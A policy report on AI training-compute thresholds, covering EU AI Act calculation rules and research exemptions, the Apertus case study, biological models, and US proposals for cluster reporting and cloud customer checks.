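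The formula works for "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full parameter count would overstate the compute. Their developers have to count the operations the model actually performs in each pass.

The other method is the hardware formula already used for Colossus: chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds. It suits a computing centre, whose job records contain the number of machines and the hours. The Commission applies it to a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

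Utilisation is often the most uncertain input. Raising it from 40% to 50% increases the compute total by a quarter. The number format can cause a larger error. The Commission counts every operation equally, whether the numbers have 8 bits or 64, whereas the American export measure, total processing performance (TPP), gives more weight to longer numbers. The peak speed in the formula must therefore match the format used in training. Using a chip's 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run would roughly double the total.

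Even with the right inputs, the two methods can give different totals. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The chips perform this extra arithmetic, but the Commission lets developers leave it out. A developer who starts from measured chip activity may need to subtract it.

### How long JUPITER would need

JUPITER, Europe's fastest public supercomputer, has about 24,000 AI chips. With a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, the whole machine would perform:

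24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 1.04 million seconds, or about 12 days. The chip-hours in the table apply to any machine with the same chip speed and utilisation.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Time on the whole of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 4 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 690 million | 3.3 years |

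The last row is roughly the training compute of today's leading models, according to a figure in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The estimate is approximate because developers seldom publish their totals.

A research team could pass 10²³ floating-point operations in an afternoon with the whole machine, or in about 30 hours with a tenth of it. Reaching 10²⁵ with the same tenth would take four months. A centre would notice an allocation of that size, and could ask any project applying for several million chip-hours whether it plans to train a general-purpose model. The AI Act has research exemptions, so it may not apply to a model that passes a threshold. These exemptions matter for public projects such as the Swiss model Apertus.

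### What the EU includes in the total

The European Commission uses a narrower count for the lower threshold, 10²³, than for the upper one, 10²⁵. The lower count includes only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters, while the upper count includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one.

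The broader count includes the compute used to produce discarded material, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. A developer that combines the parameters of several existing models adds the training compute of each. The developer's own later fine-tuning also counts, even after release, because the Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the main run as work on the same model.

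Developers can leave out the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell that data apart from other public data. They can also exclude safety tests and failed experiments that added only to the staff's knowledge. Also excluded are training a separate "reward model" that scores the main model's answers and training the parent model in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

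The exclusion for distillation can make a large difference. Suppose a company uses Llama 3 405B to generate 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best trillion, and trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step uses 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the small model takes only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The broader count comes to just over 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, and most of that compute was used to generate text that the company discarded. If the company published all the text, the compute used to generate it would not count either.

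On the narrower count, the small model's training compute is less than half of the 10²³ floating-point operations that would normally make it general-purpose, although its parent's is almost four times the systemic-risk threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to match its parent. The Commission can still treat it as general-purpose if it turns out to be exceptionally versatile, but somebody would first have to notice that it is.

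### When someone else modifies a model

A Commission spokesperson points out in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses adapt existing models instead of building their own. Such a business becomes the legal provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the business doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

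For Llama 3 405B, a third of the original training compute is almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 15 days on all of JUPITER. For the 600-million-parameter example, it is 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 75 minutes. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A research group that continues training a small model and then puts it on the market could therefore become a provider after a fairly small run.

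For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one inherits that status, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the safety duties.

The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold, and presented the rule mainly as preparation for the future. The threshold can miss dangerous modifications, because fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with harmful requests takes very little computing. However, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That test is more useful than the number for the modifications that worry safety researchers most.

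### How many models exceed the higher thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) takes Epoch AI's estimates of the number of models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025 and extrapolates from past growth.

| Threshold | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

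Interpolating between the medians for the two dates, assuming steady percentage growth, gives about 65 models above 10²⁵ and 11 above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. This is broadly in line with Bertuzzi (2026), who wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. None of these figures includes models that companies use only internally.

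The forecast suggests that a fixed 10²⁶ threshold will cover more models in 2028 than the EU's 10²⁵ threshold did in 2025. The number of companies affected will grow more slowly, since one company can release several models.

### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a first filter. The regulator uses it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decides how to treat them using other evidence, such as tests of what they can do. The practical advantage is that a developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, when it cannot yet be tested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends compute as an initial measure, but warns that better data and model designs can raise capabilities without more computing.

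Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejects much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) repeats the objection about efficiency gains and adds that most well-known commercial developers don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders can't check whether a model is above the threshold.

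Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have strengthened Hooker's case since then. Part of their ability comes from further training, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer reinforces the successful attempts. The EU total includes this training, and probably also the computing spent on the attempts, because the attempts are a kind of private synthetic data. But a finished model can also do better by working longer on each question, and this run-time computing doesn't count towards any training threshold. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ considerably in ability while having the same legal total.

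One possible fix is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw number of operations (FLOP) for improvements in algorithms. Heim and Koessler discuss it as one of several alternatives to training compute. It would track capabilities more closely, but a regulator would first have to decide how much to adjust for each improvement, and developers could dispute each decision. A major advantage of raw FLOP is that a computing centre can check it against machine hours.

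Hooker argues convincingly against using total training compute as a measure of danger. The objections are weaker against using it to decide which developers to question first, because capability tests also need a rule for which developers must run them. But even a first filter has to keep up with the technology. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the EU threshold was at the bottom of that range and the American one was higher. If the leading models are now near 10²⁷ FLOP, the American threshold is roughly where the EU's was then, and the EU's also covers models well behind the best.

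### Pressure to change the numbers

The European Commission's 2025 consultation draft proposed setting the lower threshold at 10²² FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) noted, but the final guidelines raised it to 10²³. Several of the draft's example models had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided that the law was not meant for such models.

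The upper threshold has been harder to change, although the Act instructs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary by a "delegated act", which doesn't require new legislation from Parliament and the member states. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*.

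LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but that work on the criteria for systemic risk would wait. In April the Commission had still not committed to a new number. Its scientific panel on AI discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control in November, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) does not list the threshold among the topics.

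Many American proposals now combine a compute threshold with a financial one. Utah's HB 286, which failed this year after the White House opposed it, reserved its heaviest duties for developers that met thresholds of both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A revenue test is more useful for limiting the regulatory burden than for identifying risk, because it exempts small companies with dangerous models along with universities and startups that have borrowed a lot of computing time.

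The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would also start at 10²⁶. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced in November that stricter state laws would remain in force under it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If that change stays in the bill, a state could presumably keep a lower threshold than the federal one.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill. He says the bill treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models and will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But the company's June policy framework, on which the bill builds, covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion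 on AI research, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. If the bill keeps that condition, it would not cover a startup below both figures, however much computing the startup used.

Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

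## When AI law covers scientific models and public supercomputing centres

A university that trains a language model on a public supercomputer can have the same legal duties as a company. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that the EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and people who give their models away. Scientific work can still fall outside the Act because of its purpose or because the model hasn't been released yet.

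### The two research exemptions in the EU

Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI models and systems, and their output, if they exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption has no upper limit on training compute and no end date. A protein model that a university laboratory uses only in its own experiments should qualify. It would probably stop qualifying if a hospital began using it to choose treatments. General-purpose models fit the exemption poorly because their developers usually want people to use them for many purposes.

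Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The exemption includes product-oriented work, according to *Recital 25* of the Act's explanatory preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a company can rely on it as much as a university can.

The timing exemption seems to conflict with the duty to notify the Commission of a very large model, because that duty can arise before training starts. The conflict mostly disappears if the duty applies only to developers who intend to release the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports that reading, because it says the duty concerns models "to be placed on the EU market". A university planning a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore decide early whether it will release the model.

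Neither exemption covers the ordinary AI tools that scientists use. A commercial chatbot remains subject to the Act when a chemist uses it, because its developer didn't build it only for research. EU data protection law still applies to personal data in an exempt project.

### When publishing the weights ends an exemption

A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it charges nothing. The Act's preamble lists downloads and access over the internet among the ways to supply a model. It is less clear whether a university acts commercially when it posts a model's weights with a scientific paper.

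The word "commercial" must exclude some releases, and the Commission raised its lower compute threshold partly to leave out models that academics had trained purely for research. But the Act also exempts open-source models that earn their developers no money, and that exemption would be largely unnecessary if free release never counted as placing a model on the market. A university that invites companies to build products on its model should assume that it has done so. A group that publishes weights only so that other scientists can check a result has a better case for exclusion under Article 2(6).

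A licence limited to research would strengthen that case, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists research-only and non-commercial restrictions among the terms that disqualify a model from the open-source exemption. If the regulator rejected the group's research argument, the group would have all the duties that apply to an ordinary general-purpose model.

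The European Commission also treats a model as placed on the market, even if its weights are private, when its developer uses it internally for a process that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. A university that used its own language model to sort student applications could meet this test.

Adding a user interface to a model makes it an "AI system", to which other parts of the Act apply. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a demo on a research group's website may count as such a system. The group would then have to check the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses as well as those on general-purpose models.

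A laboratory outside the EU can explicitly exclude use of its model in the EU. If a company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### What open-source release excuses

Under the open-source exemption, developers don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or give documentation to companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

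To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, but may require them to credit the developer. According to LexBlog, the licence may also restrict dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria, and the developer may verify who its users are.

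The developer must not make money from access either. It would lose the exemption if it charged companies, even if academics could use the model for free, or if it ran advertising on the only site where people can use the model. It may sell optional support if the model works fully without it.

### Apertus

The Swiss model Apertus is an example of how these rules apply to a large public project. Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, trained it on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. In September 2025 they released versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. They released version 1.5 in July 2026.

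Apertus is outside the pure research exemption. Its licence allows commercial use, and its developers promote it to companies and public administrations. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* reports that the canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents and that a news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. The project's own filing, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), gives 14 July 2026 as the date of version 1.5's placement on the EU market.

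#### Above one threshold and below the other

The usual shortcut of six operations per parameter per token gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model. *Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which includes operations that the shortcut ignores, such as those that relate each token to the others in the text. Both figures fall between the EU's two thresholds, as does the smaller model's total of about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

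Estimating the training compute from the machine's records could have led to a different legal conclusion. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that training took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours. The chips have roughly the same peak speed as the H100s in the Commission's worked example. At the 50% utilisation assumed in that example, 6 million hours would come to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. The team's own total implies that the chips averaged a little over 30% of their peak speed. A computing centre that helps a project with its estimate should therefore supply measured utilisation rather than an assumed value.

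Version 1.5 is closer to the limit. The developers trained the large model on another 2 trillion tokens, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's release page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. At the same amount of computing per token, the total is now about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and roughly 5 trillion more tokens would take it to the limit of 10²⁵. The margin is smaller in practice, because fine-tuning and generating some of the synthetic data that the team says it used also count.

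Apertus would then lose its open-source exemption, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. The provider could contest the systemic-risk label. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, has said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", but benchmark results would carry more weight in such a challenge.

#### What the developers had to publish, and what they did

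| Duty | Does it apply to Apertus? | What the developers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | no, if the open-source exemption applies | published a technical report, code and intermediate versions of the first release |
| Documentation for companies that build on it | no, on the same condition | published model descriptions and instructions |
| Representative in the EU | no, on the same condition | named none in the 2026 summary |
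| Copyright policy | yes | published a policy and removed data from sites that block AI crawlers |
| Public summary of training data | yes | published one for each release |
| Systemic-risk duties | no, below 10²⁵ FLOP | ran safety tests anyway |

The first release came a month too late for the transition period, which gives models on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The project published its first training summary the day before the model. AIAL's *Apertus* (2026), an outside evaluation, gave that summary 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness. The summary for version 1.5 is marked as last updated three days after the release. The rules require a summary before release, but an earlier version of the summary may have been published in time.

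The developers publish a document called a code of practice, which describes their own practices, but they have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. They therefore have to show by other means that they meet their remaining duties.

The download terms for version 1.5 could jeopardize the exemption. Users must accept a use policy and share their email address and username with the developers. Developers are allowed to verify users, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, processing personal data in return for access may count as making money from the model unless it serves only non-commercial security purposes. The exemption may therefore depend on how the developers use the addresses. Announcing new versions, for example, would help users but is not obviously a security measure. If the project lost the exemption, its main gap would probably be the lack of an EU representative,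 since it has already published so much documentation.

#### Who is the provider?

When several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, though BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* says that this needs a case-by-case assessment. The Apertus filings name the Swiss AI Initiative as the provider of the first version and the Swiss National AI Institute as the provider of version 1.5. ETH Zurich and EPFL back both bodies, but a regulator would need to know which legal entity is responsible for answering its enquiries and paying any fine.

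A supercomputing centre becomes a provider if it develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Supplying node-hours doesn't make it one, but CSCS did more than that. Its staff are among the contributors to the technical report, mainly for their work on infrastructure, and EPFL names the centre as one of the three organisations that released version 1.5. A consortium agreement that appoints one provider, ideally signed before training starts, would settle most of the doubt.

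Hosting a finished model is a separate role from providing it, so Hugging Face doesn't become the provider when the developers upload their weights there. Public AI calls itself the model's "official international deployer" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, and CSCS is launching its own service for its users. Public AI and CSCS may each have duties for the chat service or other system they run, but the provider keeps the duties for the underlying model.

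### Universities and public bodies in the United States and South Korea

The American state laws depend less on research exemptions because their compute threshold is much higher. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 15 times the compute used to train the first large Apertus model. At the pace of that training run, the Swiss team would have needed almost four years to reach it.

California's SB 53 has no general exemption for scientific research comparable to the EU's. Ziosi and her co-authors say it relies on frontier AI companies to design their own risk management and lets public bodies verify the results. The law also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would serve researchers, so the state could become a compute provider as well as a regulator.

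The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities from the definition of a large developer to the extent that they were doing academic research. The exclusion might not have covered a university's sale of access to its model.

The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois protect a small research institute but not necessarily a large university. The University of California takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it through its hospitals, far above the $500 million threshold in California's law. For a university of that size, the compute threshold is almost the only thing that keeps it outside the heavier duties. If public centres ever offer researchers 10²⁶ operations for a single model, California will need to clarify how its heavier duties apply to them.

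South Korea's AI Basic Act defines an AI business operator broadly enough to include public bodies that carry on AI-related business, so a university or ministry isn't exempt merely because it is public. The Act does exempt AI used only for national defence or security. Present academic models fall well below the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2025 draft decree, so the special safety duties wouldn't apply to them.

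### Biological models

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report AI models to the federal government if training used more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, because of concern that a specialised model might help someone design a pathogen even if it was trained with far less computing than a leading chatbot. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

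Evo 2 is one model the order would have covered. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed it with Nvidia and several universities. It learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter of a sequence, and it can then generate new sequences or estimate the effect of a mutation. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the six-operations formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 22 times the revoked threshold but about 2% of the threshold in the state laws.

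The EU's rules for general-purpose models probably don't cover Evo 2 either, however much computing its training took, because like a weather model it doesn't generate human language. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but only if it is a general-purpose model, so it probably couldn't designate Evo 2.

As a voluntary precaution, the developers trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This makes the published model less useful for designing such viruses. But its weights are public, so someone who has the missing genomes could train it further on them.

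None of the five thresholds in force or in draft in the EU, the three American states and South Korea sets a separate limit for biological models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead proposed acting later, when someone orders synthetic DNA. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. Screening can catch a dangerous design whether it came from Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook. It works less well against a buyer who uses a supplier outside the scheme, and the software may not recognise a sequence that looks unlike any known pathogen.

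As models of proteins and DNA grew, the old 10²³ threshold would also have required reports on many harmless ones, and universities and non-profit institutes would have had to do much of this work. A better rule would probably start with the training data or the tasks a model can perform, and use compute only to exclude very small projects.

### The conditions that public centres set themselves

Researchers who use a public supercomputer usually have to deal with the site's own rules long before any AI law. They have to describe the project, identify the people who will have accounts, and accept conditions on data and security. These rules apply to climate simulations as well as AI models.

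The presidential order that launched the Genesis Mission also required the DOE to set procedures for vetting and authorising users. Partners outside the federal government must meet common standards for cybersecurity and data access, and comply with the rules on classified information, privacy and export control. A company that contributes a model to the mission could therefore face stricter conditions when using a government dataset than when using its own cloud.

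DOE Order 142.3B also requires the department's laboratories to review foreign nationals' access to sites, information and technology, which can include remote access. The review considers both the person and what they want to use, so a physicist may get permission for one project but not another. It would make sense for Oak Ridge to apply the same checks to paying customers of Lux, its new machine, whether the laboratory finds them itself or AMD brings them in.

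Access to EuroHPC's share of a supercomputer depends largely on whether the user's organisation is based in the EU or in a country that takes part in the relevant EU programmes. An Iranian doctoral student at a German university may therefore meet this condition through the university, but the hosting site can still apply its own security checks, and export conditions on American chips may add further requirements. Projects must have a civilian purpose, and researchers who receive free computing time for open science must report their results.

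Vetting a supercomputer's users gives a centre little control over a model after it is published. Anyone can use the smaller Apertus 1.5 model through Public AI's chat service without logging in, while CSCS limits its own service to its users and, through them, the Swiss academic community. A centre worried about what strangers might do with a model would do best to discuss publication when it allocates the node-hours.

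### How heavily the rules fall on research

The model rules mostly do not affect scientific computing. The main exception is a research group that trains a broad language model using more than 10²³ FLOP and then releases it in the EU.

Researchers still have reason to worry about the work needed to establish this. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* advises them to check whether their work involves a prohibited system, a high-risk system or a general-purpose model. This check is difficult for a doctoral student who wants to put a demo online, and an ethics office used to medical trials may not know the answer.

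Apertus gives some idea of the work involved when the law does cover a project. Two of its advisers came from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. The developers removed material from websites that had blocked AI crawlers, and applied those choices to copies of the sites going back to 2013. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this reduced their main English dataset from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and their multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion. A small group may find the legal work harder to manage than the loss of 4 to 8% of its data.

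The Act didn't cause all of that cost. The Swiss team wanted to show that a fully open model could respect website owners' wishes, and it published much more than an open-source provider has to. A university group with a model just above 10²³ FLOP could meet its two remaining duties at far lower cost. It would still need someone to write a copyright policy and account for every large dataset. Accounting for the datasets is much easier if the group keeps records while it collects the data.

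## Reporting large clusters and checking cloud customers

In 2023 and 2024 the US government and California's legislature tried four times to impose legal duties on the owners of large clusters and on cloud companies. A presidential order of October 2023 required owners to report large clusters until January 2025. Two other federal proposals and a Californian bill never took effect. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires owners to report a cluster because of its computing power, or requires cloud companies to find out whether an American customer is training a frontier model.

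### The 2023 order and its cluster threshold

Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered clusters as well as models. It told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

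That speed fits the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The order covered clusters that could complete a reportable training run in about a month at 40% utilisation. A cluster half as fast would have taken 58 days and would not have had to be reported, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

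The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits, and the order didn't say which format to use. Colossus exceeded the threshold in either format. Lux reaches a fifth of it at 8 bits, while Solstice would easily exceed it if Argonne gets its 100,000 GPUs.

The department's power to demand reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to defence. The White House announced in January 2024 that companies now had to report their most powerful models and the clusters able to train them. Officials could learn from a cluster report where the capacity was but not who was using it, much as with the inspections of exported computers in the 1990s.

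### Quarterly reports to BIS

In September 2024, while the order was still in force, BIS proposed a permanent version. American companies, organisations and individuals would have had to notify it every quarter if they had a large cluster or planned to acquire one within six months. The same requirement would have applied to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions about the security of the training process, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who had reported and then had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

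BIS kept the speed of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. An owner therefore could not have avoided the rule by splitting a well-connected cluster between two buildings. BIS also specified speed "without sparsity". Chip makers often advertise a figure that assumes the chip can skip certain zeros, which doubles the apparent speed.

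BIS expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies. The maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act was a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial next to the cost of a cluster like Colossus, so any deterrence would have come from the threat of prison and the embarrassment of prosecution.

### Foreign customers of American clouds

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 dealt with customers of IaaS providers. It grew out of an order aimed at hackers who rent American servers under false names. Trump signed that order in January 2021, at the end of his first term. The 2023 order added AI training, so the proposal had two parts, one much broader than the other.

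The part on identity would have required American IaaS providers to verify every foreign customer, however little the customer spent. Providers would have collected customers' names, addresses, payment details, contact details and the IP addresses they logged in from, and kept these records for two years after the account closed. Because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking, it would have had to ask Americans some questions too. A provider could have applied for an exemption if it ran an approved programme against abuse. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks, and providers would have had to drop any reseller that didn't.

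The part on AI would have applied when a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The provider would have had 15 days to report who the customer was, roughly how many operations the training run would take, and when it would start and finish. Commerce planned to set the technical threshold in a later notice. The 2023 order's provisional test required both 10²⁶ training operations and a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

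Commerce had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked the 2023 order, and the revocation removed the basis for the AI reports. It did not affect his own 2021 order, so the department could still finalise the rules on identity checks.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 went further than the federal proposals because it covered American customers and required the operator to act. According to the California Legislature's digest, a cluster operator needed written procedures for any customer using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The operator had to ask for the customer's business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

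Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to rules based on a model's size and cost without regard to how people would use it, but he did not specifically object to the cluster duties. SB 53, which California passed a year later, does not include those duties.

| Measure | Trigger | Information | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | possessing or acquiring a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second | existence, location, computing power | none in the order itself; Commerce had 90 days to start collecting | $10,000 and a year in prison | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
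| BIS proposal, September 2024 | the same speed, or a run above 10²⁶; also plans for the next six months | notice, then answers on security, weights and safety tests | quarterly; 30 days for answers | $10,000 and a year in prison | not final when the order fell |
| Commerce IaaS proposal, January 2024 | any foreign account; separately, training of a large model for a foreign customer | identity, payment and log-in records; size and dates of the run | 15 days for a training report | civil: $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the deal's value; criminal: $1 million and 20 years | not final when the order fell |
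| SB 1047, California, 2024 | a customer using enough computing to train a covered model | identity, payment, purpose, intention to train | checks before use; records for seven years | $50,000, then $100,000; $10 million in total for related violations | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

### How a customer check would work

The proposals resemble a scheme that Egan and Heim (2023) set out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Egan and Heim take the idea from banking, where banks must by law identify their clients and report suspicious activity. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) develop it in *Governing Through the Cloud*, in which compute providers act as go-betweens that keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them.

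Suppose a customer asks a cloud provider for 50,000 H100s for 60 days. The provider first establishes who the customer is, who owns it and where the money comes from. Egan and Heim want a compute threshold that exempts customers far below the scale of frontier training, which would be almost every customer of a large cloud. They want the government to adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

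A contract for 72 million chip-hours provides about 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the provider can detect the large workload before it begins. A customer trying to avoid detection would rent the chips in smaller lots under several names. To detect this, the provider has to check customers' identities and group accounts by owner and source of payment. If the customer splits the run among several clouds, only an agency that receives reports from all of them can calculate the total computing power used.

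The provider should also keep records of the chips and hours used, the log-ins, and what the customer said about its purpose. How long it should keep them depends on what they are for. Two years, as in the federal proposal, is enough to investigate a recent cyberattack. A model can stay in use for longer, so the seven years in SB 1047 would be more useful for tracing where a dangerous model came from.

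The provider then reports to the government. A report due 15 days after the deal could arrive halfway through a 29-day run. BIS's quarterly notices would have included plans for the next six months, giving officials a much better chance to ask questions before training starts. Egan and Heim also stress that the government needs staff who can administer the scheme and work out its details with industry.

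Suspension is the last step, and a mistaken one could do great damage. Stopping a run of this size for a week leaves 50,000 chips idle. A provider that is liable for missing a violation but not for a wrongful suspension would be tempted to suspend too readily. A workable rule would let the customer save its work and appeal quickly. These safeguards need not delay the response to an emergency such as the July attack on Hugging Face, where the machines involved were already attacking somebody.

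### What the provider can see without reading the data

Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers mostly already have the information they need to work out how much computing a customer has used and whether it was for training or inference. They don't need to open the customer's files, because they can judge both from outside the job.

| What the provider sees | What it can infer | What stays uncertain |
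|---|---|---|
| Bills and chip counts | who pays, and the most FLOP the customer can have used | how busy the chips were, and with what |
| Traffic between machines | whether they work on a single job; frequent, regular exchanges suggest training | a climate simulation also exchanges results regularly |
| Traffic to the internet | many small requests and replies suggest inference for outside users | inference for the customer's own staff or agents |
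| Power use | how hard the chips work; training makes many of them speed up and pause together | which model they are working on |

Bills are the most reliable of these signals. A customer billed for 5,000 H100s for 60 days can't exceed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 bits, even if every chip runs at peak speed throughout. At 8 bits, the maximum is about half of the 10²⁶ threshold. The provider can therefore rule out a 10²⁶ run from the bill alone.

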